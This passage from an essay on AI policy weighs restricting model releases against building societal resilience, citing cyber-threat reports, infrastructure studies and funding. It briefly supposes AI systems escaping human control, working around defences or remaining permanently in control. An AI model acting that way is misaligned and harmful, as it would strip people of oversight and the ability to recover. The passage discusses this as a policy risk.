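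Kapoor and Narayanan had made the case in more detail in May, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that restrictions on models depend on a single chokepoint and can provide only a few months before others catch up, while resilience spreads the defences out. When worms began to spread across the internet, people responded with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for reporting flaws rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect such work because it needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to an AI company needs only the executive branch.

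There is good evidence that society is neglecting to prepare for attacks and disruption. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it from the risks. In August more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Funding has started to arrive, including $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has committed to health and AI resilience. However, ITPro consulted more than 50 experts for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and found that they couldn't agree on what the term meant.

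Thompson objects that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers don't foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from releasing some models. Nobody can prepare a specific defence against an unknown attack. Some harms also spread faster than institutions respond. If infections double every three days, a 30-day delay means about 1,000 times as many cases. And recovery is impossible if a catastrophe kills everyone or leaves AI systems permanently in control.

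Kapoor and Narayanan can answer part of this by pointing out that resilience includes measures that work before any harm occurs. DNA screening, for example, stops an attacker whether the advice came from a chatbot or a textbook. Although this is a good answer for biological weapons, it is a poor one for loss of control, because a system outside human control could work around the defences. Society therefore still needs ways to hold a model back when the harms would be irreversible.

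The two approaches also depend on each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions can give defenders time to prepare, and OpenAI and Anthropic used secrecy for this purpose in December. But the secrecy protects only organisations that replace their old cryptography before someone else finds the same weaknesses.
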